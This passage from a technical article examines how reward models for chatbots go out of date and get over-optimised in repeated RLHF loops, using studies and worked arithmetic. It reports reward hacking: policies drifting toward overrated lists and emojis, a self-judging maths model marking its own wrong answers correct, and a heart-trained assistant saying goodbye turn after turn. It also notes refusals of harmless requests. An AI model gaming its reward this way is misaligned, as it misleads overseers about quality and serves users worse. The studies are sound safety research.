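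In the live test described earlier, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engaged, was 10.6% higher with the policy that Nie and colleagues trained on recent prompts than with the one trained on older prompts. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, was only 1.6% higher.

The test measured the policy, so it doesn't show how accurate the reward model was on either set. The reward model may have scored recent prompts more accurately, or those prompts may have helped only because they resembled the conversations the policy would soon have. Either way, a team that kept to older prompts because they were closer to its reward model's training data would have ended up with a worse policy here. But Meta retrains its reward models every cycle, and a company with an old reward model might benefit less from recent prompts.

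### Changed tastes

Testing whether people's standards change requires showing them the same systems repeatedly over time. Chatbot Arena, a public website, did this by accident. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

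For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers had higher standards than earlier newcomers. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend. The data contained no text, so requests may have changed in ways these controls missed. But Chen and colleagues calculate that, under standard assumptions, such hidden differences would need to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise.

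People's choices between answers were much steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A reward model trained on comparisons is therefore less exposed to changes in users' standards than one trained on absolute labels, such as the 1-to-4 satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues took from WildChat. If a response that earned a 3 in January would earn a 2 in June, mixing the two months teaches the model that identical responses differ in quality. A fall in thumbs-up can also come from rising expectations rather than a worse policy.

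Users' preferences about details could change even if their choice between whole models stays the same. They might tire of emojis, for example, but still prefer the stronger model.

People also contradict themselves without any lasting change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were difficult. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore have been wrong that often.

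The change looked real for some participants, because they came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Other participants' answers varied more or less at random. Kidney allocation is very different from chat, so the percentages may not apply there, but the method does. A company that wants to know whether tastes have changed can ask people to judge some old pairs again, and repeat a few of them within the same week to measure how much disagreement is ordinary noise.

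### How fast a live reward model went out of date

Nie and colleagues measured decay directly in a real product, using Meta's reward models. They trained a reward model at each of four dates, using all the comparisons collected up to then, and tested each model on every batch of comparisons. In static comparisons, annotators read a finished conversation and judged alternatives for the last response. In interactive comparisons, annotators chatted with a character and chose between two responses at each turn. Each cell below gives accuracy on static comparisons, then on interactive ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

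| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

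The September model picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time on September's static comparisons but only 56% to 58% of the time on later ones, losing about 70% of its advantage over guessing. On later interactive chats it scored about 0.50, roughly the same as guessing.

The figures just to the right of the diagonal matter most to a company running a loop. November's reward model scores December's conversations with an accuracy of 0.619, compared with 0.725 on its own batch.

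Harder batches, with closer calls or more careless annotators, can't explain the decline. The December model scored 0.742 on December's comparisons, so people's choices in that batch were about as predictable as in September's. Some of that 0.742 may come from features peculiar to the batch, such as its mix of characters, which wouldn't help the model predict choices in January.

The timing suggests that such peculiarities mattered. The September model's accuracy fell within a month and then stayed level, whereas slow drift in users or tastes should have produced a gradual decline. Nie and colleagues also conclude that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences.

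Changing preferences seem to be a minor cause. The December model did slightly better on September's static comparisons than the September model had. If later labels had contradicted earlier ones, training on them should have made the model worse at those comparisons. Nie and colleagues attribute this consistency to keeping their annotation guidelines almost constant. The evidence is indirect, because a large reward model could learn two conflicting sets of preferences and apply each to conversations like those it was learned from.

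The table doesn't show whether new prompts or new responses caused the decline, since Meta's traffic and its policies changed together. A company could test this by giving September's prompts to December's policy and having people compare the responses. If the old reward model also does badly on those comparisons, new responses could explain the decline without new prompts.

### How training finds the errors

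*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, warns that distribution shift can make a reward model's scores both less accurate and easier to exploit.

The survey (2025) therefore advises developers to watch for responses with unusually high scores but little independent support. These occur even when the reward model's errors average zero.

Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy writes 16 responses and the company keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the score's standard deviation is √2, so the winning score averages 2.50.

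To see how much of that is real, take a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal spreads, the winner's score averages 1.25 of true quality and 1.25 of error. The errors of all 16 responses average zero, but the winner's error doesn't, because a response is more likely to win if the reward model overrated it. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, true quality makes up one fifth of the winner's score on average.

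| Standard deviation of error | Winning score | True quality | Error | Share due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | One half |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 | Four fifths |

The least accurate reward model selects the worst response but gives it the highest winning score, so a team that watched only the score would mistake this for an improvement.

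Updating a policy changes how it answers everyone, unlike picking the best of 16 responses. The policy mostly learns the reward model's errors that follow a pattern. Overrating a single sentence about yeast has little effect among thousands of other prompts, but if the reward model overrates long lists, many prompts push the policy toward writing them.

In this model, true quality still rises with more selection. When quality and error have equal spreads, the winner's quality averages 1.25 for the best of 16, 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. Half of every gain in score is real, so the company would never have a reason to stop increasing selection.

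In experiments, however, quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as much longer answers. The simple model does not account for this because it draws every error from the same distribution, however far the policy has moved.

### Rare but enormous errors

The normal distribution also makes enormous errors practically impossible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size increases. When a reward model with heavy-tailed errors gives a response an extremely high score, the most likely reason is one huge error.

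As a rough illustration, suppose the spreads are still equal but one response in a thousand triggers a flaw that adds between twenty and several hundred points to its score, regardless of its quality.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that a flawed one wins | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

Selection helps at first. Then the flawed responses take over, and the winner is no better than a response chosen at random.

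A KL penalty may not prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Suppose the reference policy gives some meaningless response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08, even though its other responses are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from error, that policy may be no better than the reference policy in true quality. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

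Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly normal. They searched for high-scoring strings and found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 responses can easily miss a flaw that appears once in a million. Their more hopeful result, that quality can keep rising when errors are light-tailed, also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

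### The rise and fall of true quality

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they trained policies on the proxies' scores, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

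For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold reward:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The researchers chose the formula because it fitted, not because they derived it from theory. They link α partly to the selection effect and β mostly to errors outside the training data. In their runs, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, and β was smaller for larger ones.

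The peak is where the slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, then d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48. The KL divergence at the peak is 4.48², or about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the gain is 0.4 × 4.48 ≈ 1.79.

At any other distance, the fraction of the peak gain is u(1 − log u), where u is d/d*. This fraction doesn't depend on α or β, so the curve always has the same shape:

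| KL divergence relative to the peak | In the example | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5 nats | 85% |
| One half | 10 nats | 95% |
| At the peak | 20 nats | 100% |
| Double | 40 nats | 92% |
| Four times | 80 nats | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 148 nats | 0% |

If the formula holds, stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the gain, while continuing to four times the best loses 39%. A team unsure where the peak is is therefore better off stopping early.

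A company usually won't know both coefficients accurately enough to predict its stopping point. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 106. Retraining the reward model between rounds would change both coefficients. The formula also fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. Because a model supplied the gold reward, the experiments leave out the mistakes people make when judging responses.

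Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two similar methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and many of the runs with loose KL limits peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

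### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, a penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had much the same effect as stopping training early.

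They caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the penalty did improve the gold reward in a summarisation task. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a well-chosen penalty can stop the policy nearer the gold reward's peak. The company still has to find that peak, and it can't do so from the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall.

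A limit on KL divergence that works for one training method may not suit another. Picking the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.8 nats when n is 16. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for a similar improvement.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

More comparisons should let a company optimise further before quality suffers. Gao and colleagues saw this happen but found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the real gain can be no larger than

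σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt.

The formula contains two limits, and the lower one applies. The first is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the current prompt. The best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, so setting N = 2pM limits how much improvement the labels can reveal. The second limit is that a policy that may move only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however much information the labels provide. K should grow roughly in line with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves some of that information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

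Because the justified amount of optimisation grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, ten times as many comparisons allow at most about 2.3 more nats. With p at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by about 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold reward. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80%, and M itself 57%. The results fit logarithmic growth much better than the other two forms, but they barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third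 of the labels.

These experiments used no human labels and selected among responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. The theory also understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes an ideal scorer that rates a response as average when it has no information about it. A real reward model extrapolates and can give an unfamiliar response a very high score. Going past the limit can then make the policy worse, whereas with the ideal scorer it would only waste effort.

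For a live product, M is also smaller than the total number of comparisons collected. Meta's September reward model could barely predict which response people would prefer in December, so September's comparisons alone supported little optimisation on December's traffic. A company that uses this rule to adjust its KL limit should count only the comparisons that resemble its current conversations.

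## When errors grow from one round to the next, and when they shrink

Overoptimisation happens within one training run against one reward model. In a live loop, each run starts from the policy the previous run produced and uses that policy's conversations. An error in one round can carry over to the next in several ways, and a company can block some of them but not others.

### The paths from one round to the next

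The long-list example showed two of these paths. The policy writes more of what the reward model overrates, and the next reward model then has fewer short answers to learn from.

As a habit such as using lists spreads through a policy's responses, alternatives to it eventually disappear from the comparisons. A comparison provides evidence about whether people like lists only if one response has a list and the other doesn't. Suppose a company draws both responses independently from its policy. When 1% of responses contain a list, about 20 pairs in 1,000 differ in this way. At 50%, 500 do, and at 99%, about 20 do again. Labels therefore provide the most evidence about a habit while it is spreading and very little once nearly every response has it. Nie and colleagues partly avoid this problem at Meta by drawing the alternative responses from several models or by having a model rewrite a response.

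A company short of human labels might use the reward model itself to label the new conversations. Those labels will agree with the model's existing scores because the same model produces both. If it scores an answer listing fifteen causes higher than one listing five, its labels will favor the longer list too, and training on them can only strengthen that preference.

The policy also tends to imitate the style of the chat history. In Meta's emoji test, emoji use more than doubled although the reward model could not detect emojis. The test used fixed histories, but in a live loop the extra emojis would enter the next round's histories and give the policy more to imitate. The test doesn't prove that imitation caused the whole increase, because the reward model could still detect the exclamation marks and warm phrases that often accompany emojis. Cleaning the training text can help. After Nie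 and colleagues removed overused phrases such as "mind blown" from their training examples and prompts, repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

Finally, users change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. People who read long lists every day may likewise come to expect them, and their labels will then favour lists too.

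### Ten rounds of one small error

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses end by offering more help ("Would you like a recipe?"), and people don't care either way. The reward model slightly overrates these endings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how such an error changes a policy. If training maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, the ideal result multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, so an error of ε gives

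new odds = old odds × exp(ε/λ).

Suppose ε/λ is 0.5. If the KL multiplier λ is 0.1, the error ε is only 0.05 points, a sixteenth of the score gap between the list of causes and the question about yeast. The odds that a response includes the offer start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the share of responses with the offer rises from 1% to 1.6%.

What happens next depends on what the company does between rounds, as the table below illustrates with assumed rates. In the first three columns, each round continues from the previous round's policy and uses it as the reference. A frozen reward model keeps its error of 0.5, fresh labels halve the error each round, and self-labelling raises it by 10% a round. In the last column, the reward model is also frozen, but every round restarts from the original policy.

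| Round | Frozen reward model | Fresh labels | Self-labelling | Frozen, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 2.6% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 36% | 2.7% | 75% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.7% | 97% | 1.6% |

The differences are hard to see early on. After three rounds, someone who read 100 responses from any one of the cases would expect to find between two and five offers of help.

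The exponents add, so only the sum of the errors matters. Ten rounds with the frozen reward model have the same effect as one run from the original policy with a KL penalty a tenth as strong.

Fresh labels stop the habit from spreading but don't remove it, because once the reward model correctly gives the offer no value, training makes the offer neither more nor less common. Removing the habit requires a reward model that penalises it. If the share had reached 60% and a corrected reward model then penalised the offer by 0.2 each round, getting back to 1% would take 25 rounds.

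Restarting keeps errors from compounding, even when they grow. With self-labelling and restarts, the share in round ten would be only 3.2%. But restarting also discards real improvements, since a style that deserved its extra 0.5 would also stay at 1.6%.

### Reward models that learn from their own scores

The 10% growth under self-labelling is an invented figure, but self-scored training has gone wrong in experiments, sometimes after a very good start. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether its answer was correct, earning a higher reward the more probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a version trained with the true answers.

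When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer followed logically, and the model marked its own wrong answers as correct. Averaging the judgments of four models did not prevent the collapse. Giving the judge the true answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented it, and giving it the true answer on 10% kept accuracy stable.

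A little outside information therefore had a large effect, but the 1% figure is a poor guide for a chatbot. The researchers knew for certain the one right answer to each maths problem, while a person's choice between two replies about flat bread is much weaker evidence of which reply is better.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measured reward errors on arithmetic problems when a policy's reward comes from its own answers. The errors accumulated during training, and a growing share of them came from rewarding wrong answers. The rewards also stayed closely tied to the policy's confidence, so a mistake earned more reward the more consistently the policy made it.

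Self-labelling can also make little difference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested a reward model that was updated during training on labels built from its own scores. This method did slightly better than ordinary training with a fixed reward model. Adding information from the policy before computing the scores gave a much larger gain, which fits the view that a reward model's own scores contain little it hasn't already learned.

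A loop of this kind can stabilise and still be wrong. In a simple regression simulation, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that repeated retraining on a model's unfiltered outputs diverged. When a second model, the verifier, filtered the outputs, retraining stabilised around the verifier's existing estimates. A company that filters conversations with a reward model should likewise expect the policy to converge on the reward model's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

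A company that can't afford new labels can make better use of its old ones by reweighting them. Ackermann and colleagues' method gives more weight to labelled responses that the current policy would be likely to write, and repeats this as the policy changes. It produced better policies in their summarisation and chatbot experiments. But reweighting can't show what people think of a kind of response that is missing from the old data, such as a list of fifteen causes.

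### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests what happens when a team retrains the reward model every round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human judges, and its scores were the gold reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

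In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge chose between them. The researchers trained a new proxy on those choices, then trained the policy on the proxy's scores for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds, and measured the gold reward on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They varied which comparisons the proxy learned from, how they combined proxies from different rounds, and which policy each round started from.

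Retraining clearly helped when training restarted from the original policy. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in every design. Average scores also didn't show part of this overoptimisation. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, they still diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point.

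Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, but by round four the pool held 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. When the researchers mixed old and new comparisons but kept the total fixed, the result was only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from having more labels.

Combining the proxies themselves added little when they were small. With the larger proxies, combinations came close to the results of pooling the data.

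The starting policy determined whether a loop recovered from a bad round. Runs that continued from the last policy and used the fixed-size mixture of old and new comparisons overoptimised again in round two and never recovered. Their average gold reward was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Runs that used the same kind of data but restarted from the original policy improved every round.

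Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. After so much training, the policy produced few distinct responses, so even a better reward model had few alternatives to score. The ten-round illustration doesn't include this effect, because in it the policy still writes some responses without the offer of help. Performance improved on average when each round started partway between the previous starting point and the last policy, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover.

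The experiment was easier than a live product in several ways. The simulated judge's labels were correct by definition, and its standards did not shift over time or with exposure to the policy's writing. The instructions came from a fixed dataset, so no user adapted to the policy and no chat history carried its style forward. These conditions favour self-correction, so labels from people would probably correct errors more slowly.

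Other features made the experiment harsher than typical production training. Few production teams would train for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that small reward models are easier to exploit than large ones. A company that stops each round early may be able to continue safely from its last policy. Wolf and colleagues' compromise also worked better with the larger proxies. The experiment ran for only four rounds, which is too few to show what happens after twenty.

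Restarting is also harder in a live product than in this experiment. Nie and colleagues describe fine-tuning each version of Meta's characters from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint. But the training data includes high-scoring responses to recent traffic, and the prompts contain chat histories that earlier versions helped write, so a new version can pick up old habits from the data.

### When repeated retraining settles

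The same problem arises with any prediction that changes what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges more interest, and so makes default more likely. They call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model. Wolf and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF, where the model is the reward model and the data are responses from the policy trained on its scores.

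Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model, β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the training loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, at most about a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If it is 0.9, at most about 35% remains.

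The loop can converge and still do harm. Suppose 70% of people would choose a list over a paragraph if the chatbot had no influence on them. As the reward model's prediction rises, the policy writes more lists and people get used to them, so every ten points of prediction above 50% raises the share who choose lists by two points. If the reward model starts by predicting 50%, 70% of people choose lists. Once it is retrained to predict 70%, 74% do. After the next retraining the share is 74.8%, and it eventually settles at 75%, five points higher than it would be without the chatbot's influence.

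This arithmetic follows a coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues. At 75%, the reward model's predictions are exactly right, so comparing them with people's current choices would show no error and would miss the five points that the loop had added. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, a stable model predicts nearly as well as possible, but this doesn't show whether a company's users are better served.

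Some loops never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Every retrained model is wrong about the data it causes, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. A chatbot could behave similarly if it gave everyone lists as soon as the reward model slightly favoured them, and readers then tired of lists. Rejection sampling bases decisions on whether a prediction passes a threshold, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such sudden changes are common when decisions are made that way.

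A chatbot's loop probably doesn't satisfy the convergence condition. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it, so ε may have no useful upper limit. Large neural networks also lack the convex loss that the theorem requires. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, though real loops may still converge. A stronger KL penalty should help because it makes the policy change less for a given change in scores.

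Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes a more optimistic argument that holds even when the model strongly influences its own data. He assumes that part of each label reflects something the model can't change, such as the quality of the response. On average,

label = α × quality + β × current score,

where β is now the strength of the model's influence. Retraining makes the next score equal to this label. If β is below 1, each round shrinks the error in the score to β times its previous size. With labels that are 10% quality and 90% influence, ten rounds leave 35% of the original error and 22 rounds leave about 10%. Quality wins in the end because it pushes the same way every round, while the initial error only fades.

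If β is 1 or more, the scores grow without limit. Hardt shows that penalising large scores, or rescaling them after each round, can still make the ranking of responses match their quality.

This result holds only if the model's influence is about equally strong for all kinds of response. Hardt also works out the unequal case, in which each score settles at the quality part of its label divided by (1 − β), as long as β is below 1. Suppose a direct answer has a quality part of 0.2 and a β of 0.5, while a chatty one has 0.1 and 0.8. Their scores settle at 0.4 and 0.5, so the worse answer ranks higher. The influence might well be stronger for chatty answers if people grow attached to the style. The stable part of the label may also include lasting human biases, so if people always prefer answers that sound confident, the loop will converge on confident-sounding answers.

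Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own text helps explain when pooling works. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by 10% a round. If the company also keeps everything earlier models wrote, the gap shrinks by only about a fifth between rounds 10 and 100. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, pooling helped because the judge had labelled every comparison in the pool. A pool made up mostly of the policy's own responses, without new judgments, preserves old errors.

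### When people's choices become the training data

Rejection sampling trains a policy on a selection of its own responses. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues study a similar loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). In their loop, people pick their favourite of several outputs, and the next model learns only from those favourites. They prove that the average reward rises toward the highest level the first model could reach, while differences in reward between outputs vanish. If people choose among very many outputs, t rounds are equivalent to one RLHF run with a KL multiplier of 1/t, the same relationship as in the ten-round illustration.

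An experiment with an image generator showed that a seemingly neutral reward can create a bias. The generator made pictures of ten kinds of object. Each round, it produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier was most confident about. The reward was not explicitly based on the kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix became increasingly uneven. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

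This kind of *reference data* keeps a model near its starting point, much as restarting does, but it doesn't correct the reward's errors. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays close to the reference, but when people choose among four outputs, the proof applies only if reference data makes up more than three-quarters of the training set. Sabotage is even harder to offset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who targeted 20% of the comparisons and found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

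Those studies assume that people's tastes stay fixed. Wei and colleagues let tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. Without reference data, if one kind of output starts with a large enough lead in both what the model produces and what users like, it eventually displaces all others. Users' preferences then match the model's output, so even fresh labels would not reveal a problem. With enough reference data in every round, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

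Their experiments used small image and text models with simulated preferences, so they don't show whether real users' tastes drift this way, or how fast. Some Chatbot Arena voters became harder to please, which suggests that people don't simply grow fonder of AI answers as they get used to them.

### Whether live loops correct themselves

Nie and colleagues argue, based on 15 versions of Meta's characters, that a well-monitored loop corrects itself. The share of replies to users that refused a harmless request rose in some versions but fell overall, from more than 20% to less than 5%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 and fell over the next three.

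These results show that errors don't have to accumulate. But the team had to intervene to fix the emoji problem. They saw the increase, changed the instructions for annotators and adjusted the training data. They wouldn't have done this for a habit that nobody measured, and Meta's charts wouldn't show it either.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a reason to expect some correction even for errors nobody is looking for. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, and those are the most useful examples for retraining it. The paper proves this under certain conditions, including that the KL penalty isn't strong enough to suppress the effect. A strong penalty limits the damage from an error but also makes the error harder to find.

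Correction can also be slow. In a five-round experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias that tended to accompany better responses kept growing in the early rounds. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, with some loss of quality.

Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that the people giving them share. Suppose people overrate the offer of more help by 0.1, in the units of the ten-round illustration. With fresh labels, the reward model's error falls from 0.5 toward 0.1 but no lower. The offer appears in 6% of responses after ten rounds and in 77% after fifty, even though each reward model matches people's labels more closely than the one before.

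## What went wrong in four live products

In a simulation, the gold reward shows when training has started to make responses worse. A company with a live product has to find out from live tests, complaints or employees who read the responses. Two Meta teams, Cursor and OpenAI have each published an account of such a discovery. Both Meta teams trained policies on the scores of learned reward models. Cursor converts users' actions into rewards and doesn't describe using a learned reward model to do so. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions but hasn't explained how it turned them into scores.

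### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta AI

Han and colleagues tested P[Love], their model of heart reactions, before training a policy on it. They used it to score ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show how accurate P[Love] would be for a policy trained on its scores.

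They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight on P[Love], and ran each on at least a million live prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

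Even here, P[Love] forecast hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, both within the margin of error of the live results. A team that checked the model only against hearts would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers found the problem by reading responses. At weight 0.3, the policy sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The cause was the ending bias described earlier, which had led P[Love] to score farewells highly.

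The extra uses of "bye" probably explain little of the rise in hearts. Per million responses, the policy with weight 0.3 wrote about 20,800 more farewells than the baseline and received about 280 more hearts. If a farewell doubled the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra farewells would account for only about 21 of those 280. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers also noticed, so banning the word would have left most of the change in place.

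Han and colleagues' remedy was to try several weights and prefer the lower one. At 0.1, the share of responses with "bye" had already nearly tripled, but they report no visible reward hacking, by which they mean that they didn't see the policy repeat its goodbyes. The helpfulness score fell by 0.07 points at the lower weight and 0.25 at the higher. For two responses 0.07 points apart, the helpfulness model predicts that people would choose the better one about 52% of the time. For a gap of 0.25, it predicts about 56%. They report the drops as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little, because adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score would change them.

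The live test measured hearts, and the researchers don't report whether people who got more goodbyes came back less often. They also didn't train a second P[Love] on conversations with the new policies, which would have shown whether the next reward model scored farewells even higher.

### Version 12 of Meta's characters

The team behind Meta's AI characters calculated a reward model win rate for each new version against the previous one. It did this for user traffic and for internal traffic, which came from contractors, researchers and content specialists chatting with the characters. Version 12, dated 25 November 2024, had the highest win rate of any launched version on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Nie and colleagues give these figures for the eight versions released after the public launch:

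| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
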